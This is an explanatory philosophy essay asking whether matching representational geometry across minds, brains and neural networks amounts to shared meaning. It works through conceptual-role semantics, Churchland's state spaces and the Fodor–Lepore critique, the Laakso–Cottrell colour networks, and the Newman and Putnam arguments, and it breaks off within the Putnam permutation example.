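# Does Shared Representational Structure Amount to Shared Meaning?

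## What is being compared when two minds are said to share a structure or a meaning?

The representational structure of a mind or a model is the pattern of similarities and differences among its representations, the internal states that stand for things. For example, a person may represent dogs as more like wolves than like trucks. Neural networks that have learned from text or photographs have such patterns too. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists measure these patterns and often find considerable agreement across people, brains and models. Philosophers disagree about whether such agreement amounts to shared meaning. Some hold that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same pattern of relations mean the same things. Others hold that meaning requires a link between a concept and things in the world, and on this view two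 systems could match perfectly and still mean different things.

### Four points and a quarter turn

Suppose system A places four concepts on a flat sheet, with dog at (0, 0), wolf at (1, 0), cat at (0, 2) and truck at (5, 5). System B has the same arrangement, rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise about dog. Dog stays at (0, 0), wolf moves to (0, 1), cat to (−2, 0) and truck to (−5, 5). Someone who compared the two systems position by position would conclude that they agree only about dog.

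The turn does not change the distances between the points. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical gaps, and the turn only swaps the two gaps.

| Pair | System A | System B | Distance in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | √(1² + 0²) | √(0² + 1²) | 1 |
| dog–cat | √(0² + 2²) | √(2² + 0²) | 2 |
| wolf–cat | √(1² + 2²) | √(2² + 1²) | 2.24 |
| cat–truck | √(5² + 3²) | √(3² + 5²) | 5.83 |
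| wolf–truck | √(4² + 5²) | √(5² + 4²) | 6.40 |
| dog–truck | √(5² + 5²) | √(5² + 5²) | 7.07 |

Each pair of coordinates is a small embedding, a list of numbers that gives an item a position in a model's space. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a neural network, the numbers can be activity levels. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that each unit in a layer supplies one axis, and the activity of the whole layer at a given moment is a point in the resulting space. The last column of the table is the representational structure that A and B share. Pairing A's dog with B's dog, A's wolf with B's wolf and so on is an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing of two sets of items that preserves all the relations in question.

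Something very like the quarter turn happens when someone trains the same embedding algorithm twice on the same data. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that the two runs start from different random values and end with different lists of numbers. The list for "cat" points in a different direction in each run, but a simple transformation maps the whole of one set onto the whole of the other. What an embedding encodes about an item is, in their words, "relational, not absolute". Comparing a model with a brain is harder, because nobody knows in advance which unit of the model to match with which channel of the recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) begin their case for a new method with this problem in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Researchers can avoid it by computing distances inside each system separately and then comparing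 the results. They can score that comparison in many ways, and a review cited in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* documented well over 30 methods for measuring how similar two neural systems are.

The relations on the two sides of an isomorphism need not be of the same kind. Williams's example is place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots tend to have strong excitatory connections with each other. The pattern of connections therefore mirrors the pattern of distances between spots, although one relation is neural and the other is spatial.

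The rat example also illustrates two things that people often conflate under the word "representation". Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses "content" for what a representation represents and "vehicle" for what carries that content. The firing cells are vehicles, and the places are their content. In the four-point example, the vehicles are the positions, or the activity they record, and the content is dogs, wolves, cats and trucks. All six distances are between vehicles. Nobody measured anything about the contents; whoever drew up the table supplied the words "dog" and "wolf". Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, treat three questions separately: the assignment of an interpretation to a model's numbers, whether the numbers really stand for anything,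 and what would make them do so.

### What "the same meaning" might be

Even if A and B do represent the things in the table, whether they mean the same by "dog" still depends on what one requires for sameness of meaning.

Sharing a meaning may require sharing a reference, which is the thing or kind of thing that a word or concept stands for. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. There is clearly more to the two names than their reference, because a person can believe that the morning star is visible without believing that the evening star is, and people had to discover that they are the same body. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege explained the difference by proposing that each name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is the way the name presents the thing, in this case as the bright body seen before sunrise or as the bright body seen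 after sunset.

A second thing to compare is a concept's role in thought. A person's concept of a dog comes into play when she sees something brown and furry, and it leads her to expect that the thing might bite. Two people share the role if their concepts enter into the same inferences. Role is close to sense, and Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows that differences in inference may explain differences in sense between concepts with the same reference. But concepts can share a role without referring to anything. Ramidi and Scharp observe that the English word "dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart occupy almost identical positions in their respective embeddings, near the words for serpents and monsters, though there are no dragons. Some theorists therefore put role first. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) treats reference as an optional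 aspect of a word's conceptual role, relevant to some concepts but not others.

Exact sameness of role is a very high standard. If every inference counts, then any change in a person's beliefs alters the content of all her concepts, and no two people ever mean the same thing by anything. Block (1998) notes in *Holism* that it even becomes hard to understand how a person could change her mind, since what she now rejects would differ in meaning from what she used to accept. One response he records is to replace the choice between "same" and "different" content with similarity, which comes in degrees.

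Most experiments on people can also, at best, measure similarity of content. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, study each person's private understanding of concepts and set aside whether concepts are public objects that everyone shares. Earlier experiments they review found that people agreed little with one another about what falls under a concept, what defines it and which examples are typical, though each person agreed much better with herself. In their own study, 125 participants wrote short personal definitions. The researchers converted these into embeddings, measured the distances between people, and tested whether a participant's definitions predicted which things she would count as falling under the concept. The predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of about 89 per cent set by consistency.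 So either people's definitions are only a modest guide to how they apply their concepts, or the embeddings miss much of what the definitions convey.

Even a perfect record of what a person would include under a concept is not the same as what the concept refers to. Someone who believes that whales are fish, and sorts them that way, may still be thinking about whales when she says they are fish, because otherwise she would not be mistaken about them.

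### What a theory of content has to explain

A theory of content explains what makes a representation have the content it has. A neuroscientist who reports that place cells represent places has said what the cells represent, but the philosophical question is what makes them represent places rather than something else, or nothing. Shea gives the example of thinking, while planning dinner, that each guest needs 150 grams of pasta, and asks how a state in his head comes to be connected with quantities of pasta.

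Any answer has to allow for error. If a rat's place cells fire as though it were in a different corner, it sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food, and the misrepresentation explains the failure. The error is that the firing doesn't match the rat's actual location, even though one cell's firing may drive the next exactly as it does when the rat is right.

Martínez uses a toy theory that nobody has ever endorsed to show how easily a theory of content can rule out error. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb put a viewer in the same internal state. The content of that state would then be something like "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb". That is true in both cases, so a viewer who takes the white wall for red would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the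 disjunction problem, after the "or".

A theory that appeals to structure must also account for error. Suppose that system B meets a wolf at dusk and produces its dog point. This is a mistake if the point stands only for dogs, but not if it stands for dogs and also for wolves at dusk. The six distances are the same in either case. Anyone who thinks that structure fixes content therefore has to explain how the point's position relative to the others ties it to dogs in particular.

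Representation also runs in only one direction, in that a thought about a dog represents the dog but the dog does not represent the thought. An isomorphism runs in both directions, because the same pairing read backwards preserves the same relations, so representing outer things must take more than an isomorphism between them and inner states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry lists this asymmetry among the widely accepted constraints on theories of representation. Two others it lists are that a representation can be about something that does not exist, such as a tree spirit, and that it can be about a distant thing, such as an approaching cab, rather than only the stage of sensory processing just before it. Shea adds that the contents must be reasonably determinate, and that a theory would be hopeless if it implied that every state of a system represents everything the system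 interacts with.

### Four claims, each stronger than the one before

With these distinctions in hand, "A and B share a structure, so they share a meaning" comes apart into four claims.

The weakest claim is that *the structures agree*. For A and B they agree exactly, but for real systems they agree only to some degree, which researchers call representational alignment. A high score on a measure of geometry shows, as The Transmitter article puts it, that two systems organise information in the same way, but it doesn't show what the information is about.

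A further claim is that *the agreement singles out one pairing* of the items. This holds in the four-point example even without the labels. All six distances are different, so the two points that lie 1 apart in A must go with the two that lie 1 apart in B, and likewise for the two that lie 2 apart. In each system, dog is the only point in both of these pairs, so dog must go with dog. Wolf is the other point in the first pair, cat is the other point in the second, and truck is the one left over. But suppose we move A's cat to (0, 1) and turn the sheet as before. The two structures still agree perfectly, but wolf and cat are now each 1 from dog and 6.40 from truck. Pairing A's wolf with B's cat, and A's cat with B's wolf, therefore also preserves every distance. The altered structure has a symmetry, a way of swapping its items that leaves every relation among them unchanged, so matching the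 distances no longer singles out one pairing.

The claim that *the paired items stand for the same things* is stronger still. Imagine a system C that represents musical instruments and places violin at (0, 0), viola at (1, 0), cello at (0, 2) and drum kit at (5, 5). It matches A exactly, and the match allows only one pairing, which puts dog with violin and truck with drum kit. Four points can easily match by coincidence, but perhaps ten thousand concepts could not. If so, a match on that scale would be strong evidence that two systems represent the same things, but it would not be what makes them do so.

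The strongest claim is that the paired items *have the same content because the structures agree*. Two children might learn the four words from parents who point at the same dogs, wolves, cats and trucks. Their concepts would end up in the same arrangement, the arrangement would allow only one pairing, and the paired concepts would stand for the same things. All of this is compatible with the view that the pointing and the animals gave the words their reference, and that the arrangement merely followed from how much dogs look like wolves. Shea distinguishes what gives a representation its content from how anyone can tell what that content is. Experiments that compare structures bear directly on how one can tell. They support a claim about what content consists in only when combined with a theory of content. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or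 history, deny that structure inside the thinker could ever be all that content consists in.

Structuralism about content holds that a representation's relations to the system's other representations fix its content. This view needs the strongest of the four claims. Many philosophers who think structure helps fix content have a more modest view, usually about a match between a system and the world rather than between two systems. Williams reports that they rarely take such a match to be sufficient; most also require that the system use the match in a way that explains the system's success at some task. Ramidi and Scharp are convinced that embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but they treat whether that structure represents the world accurately as a separate question. They explain the representations' meaning by patterns of co-occurrence "caused in the right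 way" by the things that people experience. On such an account, two systems with the same geometry but different causal histories might not mean the same thing.

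## Is a concept's meaning its position among other concepts?

The idea that relations fix meaning is most plausible for a word like "and". Someone who understands "and" will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet", and will infer either of those from "it is cold and wet". The word doesn't stand for any object, and a person who has mastered these inferences seems to have nothing left to learn about its meaning. Conceptual-role semantics extends this account to concepts in general. According to this theory, a person's concept of a dog gets its content from its role in her thought.

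The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed influential versions of conceptual role semantics in the 1970s and 1980s, but they disagreed about what a concept's role includes. Harman included a thinker's dealings with the world, so seeing and feeding dogs are part of the role of the concept "dog". Block limited the role to what happens inside the thinker and added a separate factor that connects the concept with actual dogs. Structuralism about content is more extreme than either version, since it holds that relations inside the system determine content on their own.

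Roles are an attractive account of meaning because very different physical things can share them. A wooden pawn and a plastic pawn are both pawns because of the moves the rules allow them. Likewise, two thinkers could share a concept even if no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. Roles also explain how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in meaning though both refer to Venus, and how people can think about dragons, which don't exist.

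Saying which inferences count is much harder. "Dogs are animals" looks like part of the meaning of "dog", while "dogs make good guards" looks like an opinion about dogs. Philosophers call a truth analytic if it holds by meaning alone, and synthetic if it also depends on how the world is. Many, following W. V. Quine, doubt that any principled line separates the two. Without such a line, every inference counts and any difference in belief is a difference in meaning, which is the holism that Block described. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, cite both Harman and Block among the many writers who would settle for similarity of content instead of sameness. But that requires a way to say how similar two concepts are, and a list of inferences does not provide one.

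### Representing similarities

Psychologists reached a relational account of representation by a different route. One of the oldest explanations of how a mental state represents a thing is that it resembles the thing, which is hard to take literally. Jacobson's *Anxiety about the internal* quotes a remark by Kriegeskorte and colleagues that a chair does not fit into the human skull. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the resemblance is instead between the relations among representations and the relations among the things they represent. A person's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to her representation of a rectangle than to her representation of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence between relations a second-order isomorphism.

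Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this proposal in 1998. He cited experiments in which researchers generated shapes by varying a few numerical parameters, then asked people how alike the shapes were. From the answers, the researchers could reconstruct how the shapes were arranged in the parameter space. Yet people are fairly poor at judging the slant or curvature of a surface. Edelman concluded that the visual system represents the similarities between shapes rather than the geometry of each one. He suggested that it does this with a few detectors, each tuned to a reference shape, whose responses weaken steadily as an object differs more from that shape. Suppose a system has detectors for a cow, a camel and a car. A horse might produce responses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and these three numbers give the horse a position even though the system has no horse detector.

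Such a system can preserve more or less of the structure among the objects it represents. At a minimum, it responds differently to different objects, but this doesn't help it handle a new one. If it also preserves each object's nearest neighbour, it can treat an unfamiliar animal like the most similar familiar one. If it preserves the rank order of the distances between all pairs of objects, then with enough objects one can reconstruct their arrangement, apart from its overall position, orientation and size.

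Shepard, Chipman and Edelman compared a mind with the world. Their idea extends to two minds, because if each preserves the order of distances among the same objects, both must order those distances the same way, whatever they are made of. But Edelman's theory does not rest on internal distances alone. His detectors also respond to objects, so a position represents a horse partly because seeing a horse puts the system there.

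### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the spatial picture to concepts in general. The activity of a layer of neurons is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As a network learns, it divides this space into regions, and Churchland identified concepts with these regions. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate this view with a diagram that places each concept's prototype at the centre of its region. On this view, an ordinary Labrador would produce activity near the middle of the dog region, and a hairless dog would produce activity closer to the edge.

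Churchland's example was the perception of faces. In the simplified version, a face has a position on three axes, each for a property such as the width of the nose, though he thought the real number was at least twenty. Faces that people find alike lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) call this view "state-space semantics" and, in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings it would explain. People largely agree about how similar things are, identify a word faster just after seeing a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

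In 1992 Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland had no way to compare one person's space with another's. Two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. Whether two people's axes both stand for nose width, for example, is a question about sameness of meaning, the notion that similarity was supposed to replace.

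The philosopher Laakso and the computer scientist Cottrell responded by ignoring the axes. They proposed that points in two different spaces represent the same thing exactly when their distances to the other points in their own spaces match. Taken at face value, this is the strong claim that concepts have the same content because the structures of the two spaces agree.

### The colour networks

To show that their proposal was workable, Laakso and Cottrell trained small neural networks to name colours. Their data described 627 colour samples by the intensity of light at 61 wavelengths. Each network had an input layer, a hidden layer and five output units, one each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment every network had three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell prepared the input in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

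- The *real* code gave twelve of the readings for each sample, as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The *binary* code gave the same twelve readings as strings of eight ones and zeros, so a network needed 96 input units.
- The *Gaussian* code turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The *sequential* code left out the readings and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

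The sequential code looks useless, but the list was in order of colour, so a sample's number carried some information about its category.

After training, they presented the samples again, recorded the activity of the hidden units, and calculated the straight-line distance between every pair of activity patterns in each network. With *m* samples there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, or 196,251 for 627 samples. The score for two networks was the correlation between their two lists of distances. It is 1 if a graph of one list against the other is a rising straight line, and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. Moving, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change the distances, and enlarging it doesn't change the correlation. The method never compares one network's units with the other's, so it also works for networks with different numbers of hidden units. A second experiment, with only the real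 and sequential codes, varied that number from one to ten.

| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different random starting weights, 3 hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another, 3 hidden units | above 0.8 |
| Real code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

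Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others agreed closely whatever their size. They had not simply copied their input, since the distances among hidden patterns correlated on average at only 0.23 with the distances among inputs for the real code, and 0.33 for the sequential code. This is good evidence that systems with different numbers of units can arrive at nearly the same structure.

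The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential networks had a really different sense, and they agreed least with the rest. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the figure of 0.3 to shorter training, and they may be right, since agreement was higher in their first experiment. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) also describes a version of the study from 2000 that compared only the rank order of the distances. In that version, every pair of networks with at least three hidden units scored high.

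Some of the agreement must come from the fact that all the networks learned to give the same five answers. A network that answers "red" to some samples and "blue" to others has to keep the two groups apart in its hidden layer. A high correlation could therefore reflect the shared categories more than any similarity in how the networks represent shades within a colour. Still, networks can learn the same task and arrange their hidden patterns quite differently, as happened in work by Dawson and colleagues that Shea cites.

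The method also requires the experimenter to know which points to pair. Laakso and Cottrell labelled each hidden pattern with the sample that produced it, and these labels greatly affect the result. In the four-point example, system A has dog at (0, 0), wolf at (1, 0), cat at (0, 2) and truck at (5, 5). Suppose system D uses the same positions but swaps cat and truck. The two arrangements have the same shape, but dog and cat are 2 apart in A and 7.07 apart in D, and the correlation over all six pairs is −0.24. If we paired the points by position instead, it would be 1. Some pairing is usually easy to find, and as Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content*, "mappings are cheap". The colour experiment avoided this difficulty because the samples linked each point to something in the world. It tested whether distances agree once those links are in place, so it could not show that the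 distances create them.

### Truth, composition and action

Churchland welcomed these results as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he still had no measure of similarity of content, and that even if he had one, it would probably be useless because it could not do what philosophers want a theory of meaning to do.

One part of that work is to explain when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and an ordinary theory explains this by assigning Nixon to the name and the property of being dead to the predicate. If a theory instead assigned the predicate a range of properties similar to being dead, the sentence might count as true while Nixon was still alive, because lying in a coma on one's deathbed is fairly similar to being dead. Fodor and Lepore also consider replacing truth with rough truth, where a sentence is roughly true if its subject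 is similar to what the predicate describes. But although dogs are similar to cats, it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats.

A defender of state spaces can reject the substitution. Each person's concept of death could apply under exact conditions, and similarity could matter only when we compare different people's concepts. Shea's theory of neural networks shows how a state space can have definite contents. He treats clusters of points in the hidden layer as the vehicles of content. All the points in a cluster have the same content, so the network makes a definite error if a green sample produces a point in the cluster for blue.

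One could also settle for accuracy instead of truth. Jacobson shares the worry that similarity does not supply conditions that a state either meets or fails to meet. A commenter on her article replies that it can supply conditions of accuracy. A toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular type of plane than a hobbyist's model, and there is no point at which inaccuracy turns into falsehood. That seems a reasonable description of how people see size or shape, but it does not suit the belief that Nixon is dead, which is either true or false. The commenter also assumes that the model has a definite target. A toy may resemble several types of plane equally well, in which case the resemblance does not settle which one it is a model of.

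Fodor and Lepore's next argument is about composition, or how the meanings of complex expressions depend on the meanings of their parts. "Brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat", which is why someone who understands the words can understand new combinations of them. If something is part of the meaning of a word, it is also part of the meaning of any sentence that contains the word. This principle fails if we replace "part of the meaning" with "similar to part of the meaning". Fodor and Lepore compare the word "cat" with two sentences, one about a leopard on a mat and the other about a damaging explosion. Since a leopard is a kind of cat, the word is close in meaning to part of the leopard sentence. The leopard sentence is also similar to the explosion sentence in one respect, because both mention a danger. Yet nothing in the explosion sentence is close in meaning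 to "cat". They add that translation would suffer too, because a finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by building each translation from translations of the sentence's parts.

The leopard example compares cat with leopard by biological family, but leopard with explosion by danger. A single measure of distance does not allow this switch. The distance from cat to explosion can be no greater than the distance from cat to leopard plus the distance from leopard to explosion, so if both of those distances are short, cat and explosion cannot be far apart. A long series of similar meanings can still end far from where it started, but only gradually.

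This answers the example but doesn't explain composition. We can't work out the position of "brown dog" from the distances between "brown", "dog" and "cat" alone, let alone the truth conditions of a sentence about a brown dog. Shea acknowledges that his theory does not suggest that the networks it covers are fully compositional. Fodor and Lepore's objection is equally strong whether we compare structures by distances or by labelled axes, and it is a serious one for anyone who offers similarity as a complete theory of linguistic meaning.

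They also argue that similarity cannot explain action. If a woman wants a diamond and believes she can get one only at the jeweller's, then other things being equal she will go there. This explanation depends on the same content occurring in both the desire and the belief. Zircons are similar to diamonds, but a woman who wants a diamond and knows only where to get zircons need not go anywhere. Similar landscapes can also call for very different behaviour if only one of them contains a hungry tiger. Things that are merely similar are always similar in some particular respect, and which respect can matter a great deal.

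These examples involve two things that one person tells apart, so they do not show that two people need exactly the same concept of a diamond. The woman's desire and belief can both involve her own concept, whatever her neighbour's is like, and the neighbour's behaviour can be explained in the same way. Similarity is needed only for generalisations about what both of them will do, and those generalisations will hold more reliably the closer their concepts are. A narrower version of Fodor and Lepore's point about respects still holds. Two people's representations could correlate at 0.95 over thousands of concepts, and the two could still disagree about whether zircons are diamonds, which is the respect that matters when they are buying a diamond.

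### Where the axes get their content

Fodor and Lepore first object that Churchland's measure depends on the choice of axes. Closeness in face space predicts which faces people find alike only if the axes stand for suitable properties. If we replace nose width with the person's weight, the prediction fails. It is also unclear why we should place apples in a space of colours, with the typical apple near red, rather than red in a space of fruits, with the typical red near apple.

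Even well-chosen axes leave open what makes one of them stand for the width of a nose. If a concept gets its content from its position on the axes, it would be circular for an axis to get its content from the concepts located on it. A further space could fix the content of the axes, but then the axes of that space would need content too, and so on without end.

In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes, Churchland says that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment, not on its position relative to the axes. Fodor and Lepore accept the appeal to causes, but ask what position then adds. If causal relations with red things can give one representation its content, why shouldn't causal relations with dogs do the same for the concept of a dog?

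When we compare structures by the distances between their points, the axes don't need any content, because rotating a structure changes the points' coordinates but not those distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* makes the corresponding point about the brain, where a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons. But the points still need content. Churchland's formula assumes that the other points are "contentful", and if each gets its content only from the rest, it is hard to see how any of them comes to be about dogs.

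Shea proposes a more definite role for position. Activity patterns whose points lie close together form a cluster and count as the same vehicle. Clustering also limits which contents we can assign, since patterns in one cluster must share a content and patterns in widely separated clusters must have different contents. The content comes from the properties of the samples that help to explain why the network's outputs are correct. This gives position a role in a theory that also appeals to causes, but it gives up structuralism, because the arrangement of the points identifies the vehicles and something else determines what they represent.

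Using distances does not remove the need to choose which respects matter either. Suppose we stretch system A horizontally by a factor of three. Wolf moves from (1, 0) to (3, 0) while cat stays at (0, 2), so dog's nearest neighbour is now cat instead of wolf. Distances do not depend on which way the axes point, but they do depend on how much weight each direction gets. Fodor and Lepore raise this problem with an example about literacy. One person thinks it important that philosophers are well read and doesn't care whether engineers are, and another thinks the reverse. They ask what principle could determine how different this makes the two people's concepts. A formula will produce a number only after someone has chosen the weights. The Transmitter reports that researchers who compare neural systems still lack a settled account of what it means for two systems to be alike.

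### Neurons and beliefs

Fodor and Lepore's most direct criticism of the colour experiment is that it compared the wrong kind of space. In Churchland's face space, each axis stands for a property that the thinker attributes to faces, whereas in a hidden layer each axis represents how active one unit is. They had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, but they complain that Churchland instead explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Physicalism does not make that explanation an answer to their question. It implies that people in exactly the same kind of brain state are in the same mental state, but it implies nothing about states that merely correspond to each other in brains of different sizes.

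They doubt that the method works even for classifying brain states. Suppose a pattern of firing in a small brain causes the animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections among them, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might have a different effect or none, depending on what else the neurons connected to.

Shea replies that the criticism assumes each hidden unit stands for its own property. If clusters carry the content instead, an extra unit need not add a property, and networks of different sizes can divide the samples in the same way. He also supplies the missing argument from similar activity to similar content, though it holds only under strict conditions. Laakso and Cottrell restrict their test to networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. Shea argues that if two such networks also sort the samples into matching clusters, there is no basis for assigning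 them different contents. The condition on outputs also partly answers the worry about the fleeing animal, because it takes into account what the activity leads to.

In Shea's defence, the distances are evidence about content rather than its source. The reasoning works because the samples and outputs are the same in both networks. Otherwise, matching distances would not show what the clusters represent. He adds that two networks can have clusters with the same contents but different spatial arrangements, and would then score badly on the test. If he is right, shared structure is not necessary for shared content, and Laakso and Cottrell were wrong to say that two points represent the same thing exactly when their distances match.

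A high score can mislead in other ways. Shea notes that two networks might arrange the samples alike without forming any clusters. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similar comparisons between brains and artificial networks can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms involved.

### Nebraska, rocks and Homer's water

Even if an axis stands for something a thinker believes, people have different beliefs and so different axes. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara that the other's lacks, so comparing positions axis by axis cannot measure how similar their concepts are.

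It doesn't help either if one space fits inside the other. Suppose one person thinks about things only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person places rocks at the same point on those three axes, but also has an axis for animacy and rates rocks as more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that these two people have similar concepts of a rock. Similarly, Homer knew that water is wet and drinkable, but it remains an open question how closely his concept of water resembled that of someone who has learned chemistry. Concepts that seem to match can turn out to differ when we consider more of each person's beliefs.

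Comparing distances at least gives an answer here. Suppose that rock and turtle are 3 apart on the shared axes, and that turtles have an animacy of 6. If the second person gives rocks an animacy of 8, her distance between rock and turtle is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. For someone with the more conventional view that rocks have an animacy of 0, it is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7. The person with no animacy axis has a distance of 3. On this pair of concepts, he is therefore closer to the woman who thinks rocks are animate than to the person who thinks they are lifeless. That may be the right result for someone who has never considered whether things are alive, but the geometry gives us no reason to think so.

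The method does better with Nebraska. Guadalajara can be another point in the space instead of an axis, and we can compare the two people on the concepts they share. Holism also becomes less alarming, because a small change of mind has a small effect. Among *n* concepts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, and moving one concept while the others stay put changes at most *n* − 1 of them, a fraction of 2/*n*. With ten thousand concepts, that is one distance in five thousand. Every concept's position is still relative to all the others, but people who disagree about Guadalajara can have nearly the same concept of Nebraska. There is still no principle for deciding how much difference is too much. A supporter of graded similarity can reasonably answer that none is needed, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

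But to compare two people on the concepts they share, we first have to know which concepts those are. Most people would readily pair Homer's concept of water with a modern chemist's. The natural reason is that both drank water and washed in it, which is not a fact about the distances among their concepts.

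## Does a structure settle what it is about?

Homer and a modern chemist both drank water, which is a good reason to pair their concepts of it, but that reason comes from outside the two structures. A structuralist hopes to do without such reasons. On this view, the pattern of a person's concepts may be so intricate that only one collection of things in the world fits it, and her concepts are about those things. The mathematician Max Newman argued against this kind of hope in 1928. He was writing about physics, but his argument is general. Any pattern fits any collection that has enough things in it.

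### Newman's objection to Russell

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our own perceptions. Suppose a woman hears notes of different pitches. According to Russell, she can infer that the causes of the notes are ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, but she can't know what that property is like in itself. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

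For Newman, two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic. His example was a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line connecting the dots of any two people who know each other. The dots and lines are nothing like people and their acquaintance, but the map has the same structure as the group.

The trouble is that the relations on the two sides can be any relations at all. Take the four-point system in which dog, wolf, cat and truck lie at six different distances from one another. Then take a teaspoon, an umbrella, a brick and a harmonica, and invent a relation among them called "remove" by copying out the distances:

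| Pair of concepts | Pair of objects | Distance, or "remove" |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | teaspoon–umbrella | 1 |
| dog–cat | teaspoon–brick | 2 |
| wolf–cat | umbrella–brick | 2.24 |
| cat–truck | brick–harmonica | 5.83 |
| wolf–truck | umbrella–harmonica | 6.40 |
| dog–truck | teaspoon–harmonica | 7.07 |

The household objects now have exactly the structure of the four concepts. We could have assigned them to the four points in any of 23 other ways, or used any other four things. The recipe also works for ten thousand concepts and ten thousand grains of sand. So if we learn only that some things stand in some relation with a given structure, we learn nothing about them except how many there are. According to Newman, a statement about structure tells us something important only if it concerns a relation we have already identified in some other way.

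Newman showed that it doesn't help much to exclude "fictitious" relations, his term for those that, like "remove", are only lists of pairs. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which a is related to each of the others and no other pair is related. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with that structure, since a is a Latin letter and the rest are Greek. We can do the same with the household objects by tying to each one a tag with the coordinates of one of the four points. The distance between the points on two tags is a real relation between the objects, and it has the required structure.

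Newman thought Russell could not dismiss the tag relation as trivial and count only important relations, because we can't compare the importance of two relations if all we know about either is which things it holds between. Russell conceded in a letter of 24 April 1928 that his claim to know nothing but structure was either false or trivial. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter's text is missing a crucial "not", and that restoring it clarifies how Russell understood the challenge.

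### Shuffling the things under the words

A person's concepts lie at certain distances from one another, but she also combines them in beliefs, many of which are true. A structuralist could therefore propose that her concepts refer to whatever would make her beliefs true. From 1976 onwards, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this would not narrow down what her concepts refer to either. In an example from Putnam (1980), *Models and Reality*, "cat" stands for dogs and "dog" stands for cats, and we reinterpret every other predicate so that no true sentence becomes false.

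A small case, modelled on an illustration in Button (2013), *The Limits of Realism*, shows how the adjustment works. The world contains only a dog named Rex, a cat named Tom and a truck named Bessie. The dog chases the cat, and there is no other chasing. We now replace the dog with the cat, the cat with the truck, and the truck with the dog throughout the interpretation of the language.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
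|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the truck |
| "Bessie" | the truck | the dog |
| "is a dog" | applies to the dog | applies to the cat |
| "is an animal" | applies to the dog and the cat | applies to the cat and the truck |
| "chases" | relates the dog to the cat | relates the cat to the truck |

"Rex is a dog" is true on both the ordinary interpretation and the shuffled one, where "Rex" stands for the cat and "is a dog" applies to the cat. "Rex chases Tom" is also true on both. "Bessie is an animal" is false on both, because on the shuffled interpretation "Bessie" stands for the dog, and "is an animal" applies only to the cat and the truck.

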